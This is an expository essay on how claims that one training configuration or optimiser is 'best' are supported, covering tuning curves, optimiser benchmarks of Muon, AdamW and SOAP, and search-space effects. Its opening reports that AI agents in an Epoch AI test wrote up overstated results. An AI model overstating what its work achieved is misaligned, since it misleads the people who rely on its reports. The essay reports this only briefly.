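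Usually nobody knows whether a much better method was available, but *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluators did know. Epoch AI, a research group, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but the agents had never seen it. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of SDPO, even though they already knew of the method.

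This is early evidence from a single technique, and a different target might have been easier. But it shows that a failed search can look successful to the person running it. Without the SDPO paper, the evaluators would have had a long record of experiments and a best configuration that beat the starting point. They could not have known from the scores that an improvement more than six times as large was possible.

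## What a claim that one configuration or method is best can mean

The word "best" can express claims that need very different evidence. For example, an agent in Epoch AI's test could truthfully have called a configuration the best it had tried, even though human researchers had already published something far better. The table lists four such claims about the photograph classifier, from weakest to strongest.

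| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be better |
|---|---|---|
| B had the lowest measured error of the 30 configurations tried | A complete record of the trials | Any of the other 29, because the scores are noisy, and anything untried |
| A random search of 30 trials in this space typically finds an error of about 6.2% | Enough trials to estimate how the scores are distributed | The results of longer searches or other search methods |
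| No configuration in this space has an expected error more than 0.5 points below C's | A certificate, which requires an assumption such as a Lipschitz constant or a kernel | Configurations outside the space, or inside it if the assumption is false |
| C is the best way to train this classifier | A lower bound on the error of every possible training method | Nothing |

An expected error of zero would establish the last claim, since no method could beat it. If the error is above zero, establishing the claim would require ruling out a lower error for every other possible method, and nobody can list all those methods or bound their errors.

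Research papers more often claim that one method beats another, for example that the optimiser Muon trains language models better than AdamW. Each method has its own hyperparameters, so the claim compares two minima:

min f_Muon(λ) < min f_AdamW(λ)

where each minimum runs over that method's search space. One good run with Muon puts an upper bound on the left side. The right side needs a lower bound, which means ruling out every untried AdamW configuration. A researcher who tunes Muon carefully and copies AdamW's settings from an older paper has hardly examined the right side at all.

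### Best for a stated search budget

A claim about a stated search budget is easier to support, because it needs no assumption about how scores vary between configurations. The usual tool is a tuning curve, which plots the typical best score against the number of trials. If a share F(y) of random configurations score y or lower, the best of k independent draws is at most y with probability

1 − (1 − F(y))ᵏ

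The median best score is the score that a search has an even chance of reaching. With five trials, it is the score that the best 12.9% of draws reach, and with 20 trials, the score that the best 3.4% reach. Both come from the same distribution of scores, so one set of trials is enough to estimate the median best score at many budgets.

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands by computing a band around F and converting it with the same kind of formula. The bands show how little can be learned about longer searches from a small search. Suppose that 48 draws all have errors above 6.0%. Up to 6% of the distribution could still lie below that error, since 48 draws would miss a region of that size one time in twenty. Twelve draws have a better than even chance of hitting such a region, so the data can't rule out that a typical 12-trial search would find something much better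 than anything seen so far. Extending the curve further requires assuming a formula, such as the noisy quadratic law. Comparing several methods also makes it more likely that at least one band misses the true curve. With three 80% bands, Lourie and colleagues point out, this happens 48.8% of the time.

Two tuning curves can cross, in which case the better method depends on the tuning budget. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tested 23 configurations each of Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks. For each method, they calculated how well someone who could try only a few of the 23 would do on average, compared with the best of all 23. They measured performance by the validation loss averaged over the whole run.

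| Configurations tried | AdamW, loss above its own best | Muon, loss above its own best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

On one of the language models, Muon's best configuration had a loss 3.25% lower than AdamW's. If the averages in the table applied to that model, AdamW would have a loss about 2% lower than Muon's with one configuration each, and Muon's would be about 2% lower with five each. This calculation is rough because the averages cover four tasks and come from shorter training runs. But it shows how two research groups with different budgets could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

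### A benchmark of eleven optimisers

Many papers have reported that a new optimiser trains language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested ten other optimisers against a carefully tuned AdamW. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, and most trained on 20 to 160 tokens per weight.

The fastest alternatives to AdamW, including Muon and SOAP, work on whole weight matrices, while AdamW scales the step for each weight separately. Muon keeps a running average of a matrix's gradient, M. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ splits M into directions, with their strengths in Σ. Muon steps approximately along UVᵀ, which sets every strength to 1 and so prevents a few dominant directions from taking up most of the step. SOAP rotates the gradient into roughly uncorrelated directions, then applies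 an Adam-style step to each.

Wen and colleagues found that a common AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Several earlier papers had used settings from the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million weights. Retuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as the advantage claimed for many rival optimizers.

Wen and colleagues used coordinate descent to tune all the optimisers thoroughly. For AdamW, they listed possible values for eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate, weight decay, warmup length and batch size. They tried every value of one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and adopted a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They then moved to the next hyperparameter, and repeated the whole process until no change helped. In one example, a longer warmup and a smaller batch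 lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

With five values for each of eight hyperparameters, one pass takes about 32 new runs, while a full grid would take 390,625. But coordinate descent shows only that no single change on the list would lower the loss by more than the threshold. Changing two hyperparameters together could still lower it, although Pushak and Hoos's experiments suggest that tuning one at a time usually ends close to the best configuration on the grid.

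A configuration close to the best may not be close enough for comparing optimisers. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in a language model's loss can correspond to a 40% change in the compute needed to reach it. At that rate, an optimiser that is 1.1 times as fast lowers a loss of 3 by only about 0.014. Changing the random seed can change the loss by almost as much.

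Wen and colleagues measured speed by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss for each model size,

L(D) = aD^(−b) + c

where D is the number of training tokens. If a rival reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and the curve says AdamW would need 13 billion, the rival is 1.3 times as fast. Against the tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. The advantage of the best ones was largest for the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. At that size it no longer improved results on ten standard language tests, where after the longest runs AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%.

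The ranking also changed with the length of training. Muon was the best matrix-based method at up to 80 tokens per weight, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at 160. The loss curves of different optimisers could also cross several times during training as the learning rate decayed. For example, one change to the weight decay made the loss fall faster early on but level off sooner. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

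A comparison with a well-tuned baseline may still not carry over to another set-up. The developers of Sophia, an optimiser that estimates curvature, tuned AdamW's peak learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below half a billion weights.

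### A different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) were similarly careful in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, but reached a different ranking. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU hours. For their largest ordinary models, with 720 million weights, the clear winners were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS, which tries to reduce the noise in the gradient. Both beat Muon and SOAP, which beat MARS in Wen and colleagues' benchmark.

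Part of the difference is that the two groups tried different methods. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so we can't tell from their results whether Muon beats it. The name "Muon" also covers more than one version. The original applies no weight decay to the matrices it updates, and Semenov and colleagues found that a version with weight decay everywhere did much better at every size they tried.

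Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size explains most of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods that reduce noise. This explanation is plausible for AdEMAMix but not for MARS, which in Semenov and colleagues' experiments did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as batch size increased.

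Differences in tuning are a better explanation for the 720-million-weight models, which were trained with batches of a million tokens. Semenov and colleagues carried many settings over from smaller models and used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002. Wen and colleagues found that the best rates for 520-million-weight models were usually between 0.004 and 0.008. They also tuned separate learning rates for Muon's matrices and the embedding layer. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one difference at a time, as Porian and colleagues did for the dispute over model size.

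The comparison of SOAP with AdamW shows that tuning a baseline is not enough if the search space is poor. The SOAP paper tuned AdamW independently, and Wen and colleagues credit it with one of the more accurate estimates of speed. Semenov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model of 583 million weights. They lowered the final learning rate from 10% to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed an extra term from the loss. With these changes, AdamW beat SOAP. The original settings were defaults in popular software, which researchers may never think to include in the search.

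### Whether the advantage shrinks with size

Wen and colleagues found that the rivals' advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. This was their most consequential finding, because developers care most about large models. From 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight. Later studies have cast doubt on this.

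Qiu and colleagues argue that the shrinkage comes from choosing poor settings for the larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by some of the same researchers, introduces Hyperball, which changes the optimisers themselves by fixing the length of each weight matrix and of each update. Weight decay otherwise controls these lengths only indirectly. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested much larger models in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*.

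| Study | Largest models | How the researchers set the learning rate and weight decay | Muon compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, first benchmark | 1.2 billion weights | Formulas fitted to smaller models | About 1.1 times as fast |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | µP, with weight decay proportional to 1/width | About 1.4 times as fast |
| Wen and colleagues, Hyperball | 1.2 billion in the speed test | Fixed lengths in place of weight decay | 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast |
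| Khona and colleagues | 72 billion, of which 8 billion are active for each token | Step sizes matched to AdamW's, same weight decay | Lower loss |

Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the cause. When they scaled Muon's learning rate by a rule that suits AdamW and changed nothing else, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion weights fell from about 1.4 times to less than 1.1. A poor scaling rule can therefore produce the pattern that Wen and colleagues reported. Wen and colleagues had checked their fitted formulas with a full sweep at 1.2 billion weights, but only for AdamW, so their larger Muon models may have had worse settings. But the two studies used different data and batch sizes, and Qiu and colleagues trained on only 20 tokens per weight.

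Training longer doesn't seem to remove Muon's advantage over AdamW either. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon over most of the training lengths it tested.

Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates using a rule that Qiu and colleagues call incorrect. They also kept the weight decay at 0.1 for every optimiser and did not tune ε systematically. Muon's lower loss is still good evidence that it can beat the AdamW baselines they used, but better tuning of either method could change the size of the gap. Which optimiser did better also depended on the measure. On the largest model, Muon with a doubled batch size averaged 63.5% on coding tests, compared with 59.0% for AdamW, but 80.8% on mathematics tests, compared with AdamW's 84.0%.

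All these studies measure progress mainly by training data or the model's computation, which leaves out most of the optimiser's running time. Akhtar and colleagues measured time as well. With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs. With equal time, Muon won on the image tasks, but AdamW's average loss was 3.4% to 7.0% lower on the language models. Muon's calculations took 56% to 70% of the training time in the basic implementation they tested. Akhtar and colleagues stress that this doesn't apply to larger models or faster implementations, where Muon's overhead can be small.

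As of late 2026, the evidence favours Muon or SOAP over AdamW for many language models when training data or compute is the main limit. The size of the advantage is uncertain, and none of the studies supports calling either the best optimiser.

### When the search space decides the conclusion

In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied how a researcher can reach opposite conclusions by changing the search space. They first repeated a well-known 2017 comparison by Ashia Wilson and colleagues, which trained an image network on CIFAR-10. SGD did better than Adam in a grid search over learning rates, with Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also tuned ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, the difference practically disappeared. The confidence intervals didn't reveal the problem because they covered only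 variation between runs within each search.

The reason is that Adam divides the averaged gradient m̂ by √v̂ + ε. If ε is enormous, √v̂ hardly affects the sum, so the step is about (η/ε)m̂, which is SGD with momentum at a learning rate proportional to η/ε. In a later experiment, Cooper and colleagues raised the range for ε until Adam's performance began to fall, and settled on values from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². At such values, Adam is practically SGD with momentum. Whether SGD beats Adam on this task therefore depends on whether ε counts as a hyperparameter or as a fixed part of Adam. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a benchmark of deep-learning optimisers, notes that the boundary between the two is often fuzzy.

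Cooper and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. They imagine a demon who chooses the search spaces and seeds, reruns searches, and deletes any results it doesn't like. Let Bp mean that the researcher concludes p from the results, and let ◇ₜ mean that the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring something about in an expected time of at most t. A procedure is safe from deception if, for every p,

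¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

In words, if the demon can make the researcher conclude p, it must not also be able to make the researcher conclude the opposite. The demon stands for the worst case, but an honest researcher can be misled in the same way by happening to choose one search space rather than another.

In principle, such a procedure always exists. A sceptical researcher can refuse to accept p unless the results support it and the demon could not have produced results supporting ¬p within time t. The demon cannot get this researcher to accept both p and ¬p, because accepting ¬p requires the very results that must be impossible to produce if p is accepted. But checking everything the demon could do is rarely practical.

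For random search, Cooper and colleagues give a concrete defence. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. Their theorem assumes a limit on how much the allowed sampling distributions can differ. No distribution may make any set of configurations more than e^γ times as likely as another allowed distribution does. The defence then works if

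R ≥ √(t·e^(γK)/K)

Suppose the demon has time for 10,000 trials and each group has 10 trials. If the distributions differ by a factor of at most 1.1, 51 groups are enough, or 510 trials. If they differ by a factor of up to 2, the researcher needs 1,012 groups, or 10,120 trials, which is more than the demon has time for.

The assumption also excludes the original problem, because a search that fixes ε at its default and one that varies it over a wide range differ by an infinite factor. Researchers would first have to agree that ε belongs in the search, and the theorem doesn't help them decide that.

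Cooper and colleagues used a looser version of the defence in their experiment. They ran 200 random trials for each optimiser, repeatedly drew small samples of the results, and recorded the majority conclusion 10,000 times. They accepted a conclusion if it was the majority conclusion often enough. In 78.8% of cases, the majority conclusion was that SGD was not better than Adam. For SGD with momentum against Adam, the share was 83.2%.

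| Agreement required | SGD against Adam | SGD with momentum against Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | SGD is not better | SGD with momentum is not better |
| 80% | No conclusion | SGD with momentum is not better |
| 90% | No conclusion | No conclusion |

The required level of agreement is another choice that affects the outcome, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this looser version. Even the full guarantee is about consistency and, as Cooper and colleagues say, doesn't establish which algorithm is better. A researcher who always concluded that SGD was better, whatever the results, would also satisfy the condition.

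### What a comparison should report

Ranganath observes that papers on optimisers differ in model size, data, batch size, hardware and tuning effort, so readers often can't tell whether a gain comes from a better method or a worse baseline. Five pieces of information would let them judge most comparisons.

1. The search space, with the range, scale and sampling distribution of each hyperparameter, the values that stayed fixed, and the reasons for these choices. Cooper and colleagues recommend ranges wide enough that performance begins to fall near the ends.
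2. The search budget for each method, in trials and in compute, including any exploratory runs that helped to set the ranges.
3. The score of every trial, including failed ones. With these, readers can work out what a smaller search would have found.
4. The seeds, and the results of retraining the selected configuration with new ones, since the winning score in a search is biased.
5. A tuning curve for each method, with confidence bands.

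*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) follows much of this advice. It gives each optimiser 50 or 100 trials, depending on the task, and states the total search budget and the winning settings. It then retrains each winner with three seeds and reports the score at the end of training, because picking the best point during a run would be another selection on the same data. But each trial lasts at most a fifth of a full run, which can favour configurations that learn quickly at first.

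Reporting the search space matters because people use their judgement to choose it, even when the search itself is automatic. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) criticises the practice of choosing a separate search space by hand for each data set, since the knowledge behind those choices is a form of uncounted tuning. It also objects to reporting only the best result, because that doesn't show how well a method would have done with fewer trials.

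### Whether equal budgets are fair

Giving every method the same number of trials can still favour one of them. The same number of trials covers two hyperparameters much more thoroughly than four. Trials can also differ in length. In Akhtar and colleagues' experiments, a run with Muon took two to three times as long as one with AdamW, so Muon's 23 trials used far more computing time. People have also spent years learning which settings work for AdamW, an advantage that no trial count includes.

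Using the same search space for every method doesn't solve this. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, another optimiser. A shared range that stopped at 0.3 would include the best value for AdamW but not for Lion. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* uses shared ranges as the simplest choice for users who don't know how the methods differ, but acknowledges that the right ranges may differ too. It reduces the problem by reporting results for four budgets, from a single run to 75 trials. For the largest budget, it narrows the ranges to those covered by the best 20% of earlier trials.

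The objection is correct. No budget is neutral, and the appropriate one depends on the question. Someone who can run only five trials should compare what each method achieves in five trials, even if one has more hyperparameters, because the extra tuning is part of using that method. Someone who wants to know which method can reach the lower loss should keep tuning both until further trials bring little improvement. Studies can differ even about which method is easier to tune. Qiu and colleagues found Muon the easiest of the new optimisers to tune, while in Akhtar and colleagues' experiments, having few trials hurt Muon more than AdamW. Plotting the tuning curves against both trials and computing time lets readers compare the methods at their own budget.

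### Scores that someone has reached

A successful run proves, apart from noise, that a score is reachable, and further search cannot change that. Anyone with the code and data can repeat the run. A claim that no better score is reachable covers every untried configuration, so a single new run can refute it. A benchmark record is therefore a lower bound on what is possible, which is also why weak baselines last so long. AdamW's results with the GPT-3 recipe were genuine, but they showed only that AdamW could do at least that well.

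Evaluations of AI models have the same asymmetry. A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it with the instructions, tools and computing budget it was given. In the comparison of nine search methods, Qwen3.5-27B barely improved on the default settings when it had to choose values for 14 hyperparameters, but did much better when it could edit the code. Someone who had run only the first test might have concluded that the model was almost useless for this kind of work. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement in Epoch AI's evaluation, but it might have achieved more with ten times the budget or different tools.

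Failures are still evidence, provided the evaluators report how hard they tried. Suppose a model fails a task in 20 independent attempts. If its chance of success were more than 14% per attempt, 20 failures would happen less than one time in twenty, so the evaluators can say the chance is probably below 14% under those conditions. They can't say the model is unable to do the task, because with a success rate just under 14%, five more attempts would have about an even chance of including a success.
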